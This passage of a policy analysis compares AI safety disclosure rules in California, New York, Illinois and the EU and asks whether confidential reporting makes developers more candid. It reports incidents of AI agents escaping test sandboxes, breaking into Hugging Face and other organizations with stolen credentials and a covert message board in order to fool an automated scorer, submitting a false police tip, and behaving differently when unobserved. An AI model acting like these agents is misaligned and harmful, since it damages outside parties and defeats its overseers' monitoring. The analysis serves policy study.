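| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training data; shortened frameworks and model reports, where necessary | List of the models that carry the heaviest duties | Full frameworks and model reports; serious-incident reports |

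The middle column is nearly empty because regulators don't routinely release companies' own safety reports under any AI law in the table. By contrast, OSHA routinely releases companies' injury data, and EPA does the same with their substantial-risk notices.

### What the company posts

A large developer's main public document is its safety framework. *California SB 53* (2025), cited here from an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

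California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That wording may give New York officials a better argument for rejecting boilerplate.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report must include little about safety beyond the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The other required items are details such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require it to publish the full assessments or send them to the state.

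*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, objects that California's law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company could declare that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI preferred the RAISE Act because it then required reasonable safety protocols, but the 2026 rewrite replaced that requirement with disclosure duties close to California's.

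The lack of a minimum standard may help candor a little, since a company doesn't have to pretend to meet one. But the penalty for breaking its own framework discourages candor. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives useful help with a pathogen in more than 5 percent of tests, and another promises to "take appropriate measures" if tests raise concern. A prosecutor could easily prove a breach of only the first promise. A company could therefore have reason to write vaguely even if only the state read its framework.

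The emphasis on publication goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared for the state's governor, which based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify." Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes the report's call for "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments concern accountability and good policy, not whether a published document is franker than a confidential one.

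### What only the state reads

The confidential reports cover incidents that have already happened and risks that could arise inside the company. California's Office of Emergency Services receives both through a secure website, which members of the public can also use to report incidents (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and is used to keeping information confidential.

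All three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the result is death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

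A thief could copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, and identifying one depends heavily on judgment. Suppose an AI agent that writes code for its own developer alters a log, and the monitoring system misses what it did as a result. One engineer thinks the agent was hiding its actions, while another thinks it was clumsily fixing an error message. Even if they agree that it was deceptive, the company must still decide whether the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. If the company decides it doesn't, there is no incident to report, and the state may never learn that the company considered the question.

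California gives a company 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. That period can begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

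The incident report can contain very little detail. California's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. That is more than a device maker's line of codes, but the company need not attach the agent's logs, explain the cause, or send more information when it learns more. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence companies must keep. Confidentiality can encourage a company to say more than the form requires, but these laws do not compel it to.

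Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a company can specify another "reasonable schedule" and only has to inform the state. In New York and Illinois, state officials must agree to the change.

An official, unlike the public, could compare these summaries with the company's public framework. The official might notice, for instance, that the company promises in the framework that humans will review every high-risk task but admits in a summary that they review one in ten.

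### How secret is confidential?

California exempts incident reports and employees' warnings from its public-records act, but they can still be shared within government. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The state exemption doesn't bind federal agencies, so an agency that received a public request for its copy would need its own ground for refusing, probably FOIA's Exemption 4.

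New York extends its exemption to reports that its office shares with other government bodies, though it can't control federal records either. The act also exempts internal-use reports filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption, since the act elsewhere requires the office to accept these summaries confidentially, but a requester could argue that it doesn't cover them.

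A company may eventually be able to report incidents to the federal government instead. California can designate a federal reporting rule as an adequate substitute, and a company that follows it need not send the state a copy of its reports, but New York requires a copy. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already have.

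New York's secrecy may also not be permanent. The act lets the new office consider additional publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. A company filing in 2027 can't be certain that the same rules will apply to its next incident.

The public should get some information from the states' annual reports. These must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The laws direct officials to send the reports to the legislature and the governor, but don't require officials to post them online. The laws also don't exempt the reports from records requests.

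Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies. If California reports one incident of deception in a year when one developer has publicly described such an episode, most readers will guess which company it was. Combining incidents also removes the details that other developers could learn from.

### The regulator's copy has redactions too

A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

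Unlike the rules for chemical notices and European drug applications, the state laws don't require the company to send regulators the unredacted text. A California official starts with the same redacted transparency report as the public. The attorney general could presumably demand the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

Redaction in AI disclosures normally hides information from the regulator as well as the public, so it is less likely to protect candor than redaction in the chemical cases.

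*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, says the law relies on companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify it. It also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The second point is closer to the text of the law, which gives officials reports but few routine ways to check them. Since finishing work on the guide, one co-author has joined the emergency office that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic.

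Illinois partly fills this gap by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the unredacted versions on its premises and take no notes.

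Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the company only has to give them access to a version with the permitted redactions. The law exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public release, so its drafters expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. But the auditor will usually be the only outsider who can tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

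The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, because it is limited to the section of the law that contains the publication duties. An auditor could still examine incidents indirectly, since a company must follow its own framework, and the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. If that description is vague, the auditor has little to check the company's conduct against.

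### Small fines and misleading statements

All three states forbid a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban should cover confidential incident reports, since it isn't limited to published documents. It excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also makes it harder to punish a company for calling an alarming result "inconclusive".

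California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. In all three states, the attorney general enforces these penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report an incident but face no fine under these provisions if they fail to report it.

California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. EPA's maximum for DuPont grew each day the company failed to report, but the state AI laws don't say that each day of delay is a new violation. By the formula in the earlier worked example, if a concealed incident has a one-in-four chance of coming to light, a $1 million fine makes a company report only if reporting would cost it less than about $333,000. News that a model had deceived its developer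 could easily cost more than that in lost customers. With fines this low, confidentiality may encourage reporting more than it would under EPA's penalties, because it keeps the cost of reporting down.

### Europe's fuller reports

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that uncertainty about the definition's scope may already have led companies to report too little. Definitions also differ among American states and foreign governments, and CSIS's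 *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that such details have often held up legislation.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a company can comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report that describes its capabilities, the risks the company found, the measures it took and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. After a serious incident, they send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and must work toward an account of the chain of events and its root cause. California's requirement of a "short and plain statement" is much less demanding.

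The public sees less of this material in the EU than in California. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The company makes the first judgment about what is necessary. A developer that releases the same model in both places therefore writes a public summary for California and a fuller, confidential report for the AI Office. Officials there could compare the two documents, which would be one of the few direct tests of how a company writes about the same product for different readers.

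Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what they receive. Outsiders can still ask for Commission documents under the EU's general access law. The Commission can refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favors release.

European penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company for answering a formal request with "incomplete" information, which comes closer to penalizing a lack of candor than the states' ban on misleading statements does.

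### The federal testing framework

The US federal government, by contrast, has asked for access to models rather than written evidence. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* came out in early June 2026, a day before OpenAI published its own plan for national rules. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to license them. A Lawfare article of October 2026, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

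The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what companies hand over with their models, whether companies must disclose known faults, or what officials have promised to keep private.

Secrecy may be easier to defend in court when companies submit information voluntarily, though the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling narrowed the difference between voluntary and compelled submissions. If companies take part mainly because they fear what the government could do otherwise, a judge might have to decide whether their submissions count as voluntary.

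Federal secrecy could also limit what state law makes developers publish. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract forbade a company to discuss a test result, the company could argue that California's duty to publish a summary did not apply. Congress may replace these rules. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws' main disclosure duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

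### Why lawmakers chose secrecy

Of the three states, only California gives a reason in its AI law for keeping some records confidential, because its constitution requires one when a law limits public access to official records. The Legislature found that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' warnings might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". An example would be a report explaining how someone got a model to help design a pathogen. In that finding, the Legislature did not mention encouraging franker reports.

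New York's act opens with ten findings in favor of transparency, safety and timely reporting, but exempts incident reports from disclosure without giving a reason. Illinois's law doesn't explain its exemptions either. The grounds for redaction in all three laws are trade secrets, security, public safety and compliance with other laws.

Article 78 of the EU act likewise lists trade secrets and security as reasons for confidentiality, along with effective implementation of the act, especially through inspections, investigations and audits. A lawyer could argue that protecting candor helps with implementation, since an inspection works better if the company cooperates. The act's preamble mentions "trustful and constructive cooperation", but only among the authorities.

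Legislators may still have believed that secrecy would produce better reports. A statute seldom records every motive behind it, and lobbyists and officials could have made the case in private. But security and candor call for different rules. To protect security, officials could remove any dangerous technique from a report before publishing it, or wait until the company had fixed the weakness. Even a delayed or edited release, however, might lead companies to hold back.

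The words "chilling effect" appear once in SB 53, in the part that protects employees who report dangers. A judge deciding whether to temporarily halt an employer's retaliation must consider how that retaliation might deter other employees from coming forward.

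## Have AI developers been less candid where the public can read them?

Nobody outside government can yet compare what AI developers report confidentially to California with what they publish, because the state does not release the reports. The closest substitute is the published reviews of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Several developers have shown METR unpublished evidence, and METR has mostly found that this evidence would not have changed its conclusions. But these developers volunteered, and they knew that an outsider would be reading.

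### Redacted passages and unmarked gaps

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on whether its Claude models might sabotage the company's work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later adopt. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, and its questions led to several revisions before publication.

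Anthropic's later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly accepted these reasons. METR thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

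Anthropic's unmarked omissions are more revealing. One test measured whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic published the results but told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. The omission made the model look more dangerous, so it is hard to attribute to a wish to reassure the public. But admitting the flaw would have reflected badly on the report too, because learning of it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

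Another omission worked in Anthropic's favor. In its public report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to its predecessor. METR thought the differences might be too large to support that argument, based partly on what Anthropic had said privately about changes in the model's scale and training. METR considered this a minor issue, but a reader of the public report could not have raised it. METR also did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in correspondence, so its mild verdict on the redactions doesn't cover these omissions.

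The clearest misstatement concerned a staff survey. In a separate risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, it said, believed the model met the relevant threshold. Five had at first given less reassuring answers, which Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere, and the company had followed up with them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence "not accurate" and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

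Anthropic itself had told METR about the missing answer, which makes deliberate deception unlikely. It had apparently decided that the employee was answering a different question and rounded fifteen up to sixteen. An evaluator caught the error using private access that members of the public don't have.

A bigger weakness was that the survey's most reassuring option was a less than 50 percent chance of the model matching an entry-level researcher within three months. Employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 49 percent would have ticked the same box. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's record in public use.

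There is less evidence about other developers. Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions or tone. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, adds that METR wrote a private report for each company and that the companies approved which unpublished evidence could be made public. Anyone who obtained the private reports could compare them with the public one.

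### When a promise disappears

A company can also become less specific by rewriting its safety framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). A month earlier, California had begun penalizing large developers that broke their published frameworks, so fear of enforcement could explain the change.

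Competition is a more likely explanation. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on, even if only a regulator can read its promise to pause. The maximum fine of $1 million is also trivial compared with the cost of a long pause. Dropping the promise may even have been candid, because keeping the old wording would have misled readers if Anthropic no longer intended to stop while others continued.

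In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, from the dangers its framework tracks, which include biological weapons. It said other policies would cover persuasion. The company may have concluded that persuasion was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or it may have wanted to avoid tests that were hard to run and embarrassing to fail. California's law did not exist yet, so its penalties can't have been the reason.

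Public commitments have also become more specific. After the security incident described below, OpenAI said that staff who receive one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outsider with access to the company's logs could check whether it keeps that promise. But OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, and California's requirement that developers follow their frameworks would cover it only if OpenAI also wrote it into its framework.

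### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. AI agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on July 20 and publicly admitted this the next day.

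That was fast, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the chance of discovery was high, so even a company that dreaded the publicity had good reason to disclose.

OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident was incomplete, describing models that were fixated on finding the answers to a test (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that as early as late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in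 early July had not understood what the agents were doing.

The admission about May is evidence against the chill claim. A cautious lawyer would have wanted to leave it out, and the independent investigation OpenAI had arranged did not cover the events of May. Still, OpenAI staff had already described some of the earlier activity at a security conference, and members of the internal team could have leaked the rest.

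OpenAI was less forthcoming than Hugging Face about technical details. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's full report of July 29 with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own post, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to say more. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's report, which was a few pages shorter but included lines of code. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. It may have wanted to avoid helping attackers or exposing its research methods, or it may not have thought the prompt important. Its blog post of the same day quoted many of the agents' messages, so the report's limited technical detail doesn't show a general reluctance to share vivid evidence.

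METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own analysis that day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they already knew how to produce the answers. OpenAI's July post had said the models were trying to steal test solutions. By August, OpenAI also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, although it still called looking up solutions a primary driver. The July explanation was probably a hasty mistake, since cheating by attacking the scorer is no less embarrassing than stealing the answers.

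Disclosure hurt OpenAI, but most of the visible damage came from the incident itself. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run of one type on hold, steps it would have needed to consider even if nobody had found out. Publicity added political risk. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported fresh calls for curbs on AI within two days. Other developers will have noticed the Bloomberg report, relayed by Reuters in December, that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems.

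The incident did not trigger California's reporting duty. The state said it fell below the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). On August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents.

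OpenAI may have wanted better rules. It also had a competitive reason, since it had already borne the consequences of disclosing this kind of incident and a stronger law would impose similar duties on its rivals. Its definition was also narrow, covering only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The message board that staff noticed in May would probably not have qualified, because it ran on OpenAI's own systems.

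### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candor, because the victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The company found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It identified the incidents on July 24, contacted the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

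Anthropic could have fixed the problem quietly, at least for a while. But data breach laws may have required it to tell the victims, and once they knew, it could no longer count on secrecy. OpenAI's example also made disclosure less damaging, since Anthropic would not be the only company with an embarrassing story. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. In the drug studies, by contrast, companies were less likely to disclose when their peers already had.

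The report was specific about the incidents. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic withheld the victims' names, which protected them but made the account harder to check.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents was more flattering than the facts it disclosed. It had told the models that they had no internet access, though they did. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is whether models behave as their developers intend, and listed ways in which they differed from OpenAI's. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing they were in a simulation, and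 that they had pursued their task recklessly. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. Candor involves both speed and accuracy, and Anthropic gave up some accuracy to disclose sooner.

The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the original search had missed. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is some of the best evidence in AI for the discipline claim, since the company found a gap in its own search while preparing for an outside reader. But METR was going to read the transcripts in confidence, so the episode shows the value of independent access more clearly than the value of publication.

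### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later.

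The police went public before Anthropic released its own report on October 9. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, describes their anger at not hearing for months. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The date of the tip alone can't show whether Anthropic found it in August and kept quiet for weeks, or didn't notice it until early October and then disclosed it quickly.

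Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, adds that Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first, but did not name the site. Readers could therefore identify only the site whose owner had already spoken. Anthropic may have been withholding detail, or the other agency may have asked for privacy.

The tip did little practical harm because the police site had marked it as spam. Anthropic still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and drew unfavorable coverage around the world. No state law would have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the risk of catastrophe was negligible. Companies may learn that volunteering a small incident brings as much bad publicity as a large one. If they now disclose fewer minor incidents, that would support the claim that public disclosure chills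 candor.

### The person who led the reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. According to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Robinson's opinion matters because the person who leads the drafting can see what is removed between the first draft and the published report. But a broken culture could mean rushed tests, ignored warnings or softened reports, and only the last would support the claim that disclosure chills candor. Even then, we would need to know whether the drafters softened the reports for the public or for their own managers. OpenAI's reply was about controls and pace, so it doesn't answer that question either.

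### Evaluators inside the building

During 2026, outside evaluators gained more access to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic also gave them more freedom to publish. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) and OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) give the terms of the last two arrangements below.

| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | What the company controlled |
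|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | Unpublished documents and written answers | Could redact or veto the review; did neither |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Over a thousand transcripts, during six days on site | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Can require narrow redactions; no veto |
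| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Material within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who keep their findings secret and can compel changes. METR, however, can publish its findings and has no legal power. An engineer who would confide in a bank examiner might be more careful around an evaluator who will write a public report.

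These arrangements should allow regular comparison of public and private accounts, since an evaluator who reads the internal incident log can see whether the published version matches it. Redactions need not prevent the comparison. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and they made edits in response. An investigation's scope can limit it more than redaction does, as the exclusion of the May events showed. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data to learn how often similar incidents occurred earlier.

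### How far older industries are a guide

Unlike companies in older industries, AI developers usually design their own safety tests, and they have few agreed measures. A drug company must normally state in advance what its trial will measure, but Anthropic could write its own survey and choose the possible answers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies report scores on a few public benchmarks, but warns that some are hard to run reliably and may soon be too easy for the best models. Without common measures, a company that fears publicity can write vaguely at little risk, which favors the claim that public disclosure chills candor.

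Once a developer releases a model, however, anyone can test it. Thousands of researchers and customers can discover that a model cheats or ignores instructions, whereas few people could have checked DuPont's blood results. This supports the discipline claim. METR's reliance on the public record of Opus 4.6 shows how useful such evidence can be. But the public can't test models that a company uses only internally, like the one that drove the Hugging Face attack.

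Because there are so few leading AI developers, anonymity protects them less than it protected Danish pilots. This supports the claim that public disclosure makes incident reports less candid. But having so few companies also makes it easier for journalists and evaluators to watch each one closely, which partly offsets the effect.

Some details could help attackers, or help a misaligned model evade its safeguards. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it isn't evidence that publication makes companies less frank with regulators. Delaying publication is often enough. For example, Hugging Face published code from the attack less than two weeks after announcing the breach.

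The most unusual difference is that an AI model can affect the evidence about itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior, a problem that full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about one of its attacks, the model's answers acknowledged possible harm more readily if the prompt said that no outside observer would see them. A developer could therefore report its tests candidly and still mislead readers. This favors neither claim, because publication can correct only what a company or its readers can find out.

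### Does silence already look suspicious?

Unraveling would lead all but the worst AI developers to publish voluntarily, because silence would look suspicious. Events in the summer of 2026 looked a little like this. OpenAI's announcement made people wonder whether other developers had had similar incidents, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs within days. Anthropic also urged other laboratories to review their own tests, which made it harder for them to say they had never thought to look.

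But a developer that announced nothing might have searched for incidents and found none, searched and hidden the result, or not searched at all. As with DuPont's blood tests, readers can infer little from its silence. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so even an honest announcement of finding none would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

METR's reviews fit the theory better. Anthropic let METR announce its review of the February report while the review was still under way. If Anthropic had then vetoed publication, the public would have known that a review existed and could have guessed why it never appeared.

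The confidential summaries of internal use that large developers must send California would allow another test. The filing requirement is public, and the law doesn't forbid a company to publish its own summary. If unraveling worked here, the developers with the most reassuring summaries would publish them, and the others would have to explain why they hadn't. But each developer assesses its own models by its own methods, so readers would have trouble telling a safe company from one that had assessed itself leniently.

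## Can rules protect frankness and still allow publication?

California requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks but keeps their incident reports confidential. Other options include releasing safety evidence late, showing it only to certain readers or limiting its use in court. Each addresses a different fear, so a rule that reassures a company worried about rivals may do nothing for one worried about lawsuits.

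### Banks' plans for their own failure

Since the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, US law has required large banks to write plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without a government rescue. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one, and the Federal Reserve (2025) released the public sections for 64 banks, 56 of them foreign. The split should let a bank tell regulators which subsidiary might run out of cash first without alarming its lenders.

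Outsiders can't read the confidential sections of banks' living wills, but they can compare what the rules require in the confidential and public sections. Bright, Glasserman and colleagues examined the plans of the eight largest US banks in *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks’ Living Wills?* (2016). The confidential section must match assets and liabilities to every core line of business. The public section must cover certain subjects, but the bank decides how fully, and in 2015 the public sections ranged from 30 to 102 pages. Citigroup, which operated in 100 jurisdictions, mentioned two foreign supervisors, while Goldman Sachs, which operated in 50, listed 14.

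The name of a bank's foreign supervisor is hardly secret, so fear of publicity doesn't explain this difference well. The rule required banks to name their "material" supervisors, and each bank decided which ones were material.

Regulators had also given banks little idea of what readers needed. Carmassi and Herring (2013), in *Living Wills and Cross-border Resolution of Systemically Important Banks*, called the authorities "remarkably vague" about why they published parts of the plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed nine academics and rating agencies for *Resolution Plans* (2016). Nearly all found the public sections from 2012 to 2014 uninformative, saying they were thin or repeated what was already public.

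In February 2015 regulators told the largest banks to include more detail in the public versions of their living wills, and most of the people GAO asked again thought the next plans were better. American Banker's *Big Banks Share More Details About Living Wills* reported that twelve large firms tried to improve their public versions after criticism. One company prepared for more questions from shareholders and got none. So regulators could get a more specific public document by demanding one, at least on subjects that didn't worry the banks much.

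It is harder to tell whether the confidential sections were franker. In April 2016 regulators announced that seven of the eight plans had been found "not credible" by at least one of the two reviewing agencies. Secrecy evidently hadn't produced satisfactory plans, but the plans may still have been frank, since a bank can describe its structure honestly and still be too complicated to wind down. The public sections were at least consistent with the verdicts, since Bright and colleagues found no sign in them that the banks had become simpler.

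When a document is split into public and confidential parts, a company could put every awkward fact in the confidential part and use the public part as an advertisement. An official who reads both can stop this if the law lets them demand a correction whenever the public part would lead a reader to a different conclusion than the full document would. The state AI laws make this difficult because the regulator normally gets the same redacted text as everyone else.

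### Publishing the regulator's verdict

Another option is for the regulator to publish its own assessment and keep the company's text private, as with the announcements of April 2016. The company then needn't worry that a journalist or lawyer will quote its wording.

*Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) describes a case in which this worked well. In 2016 the federal agency that inspects medical laboratories released a report on Theranos, a blood-testing company, that found "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Theranos had claimed that the report contained trade secrets. Outside experts used it to show that the company's testing device was unreliable, and Theranos soon voided or revised tens of thousands of results. The company's candor mattered little because employees had tipped off the inspectors, who had examined the laboratory themselves. An agency that depends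 on what a company chooses to tell it could not have written such a report.

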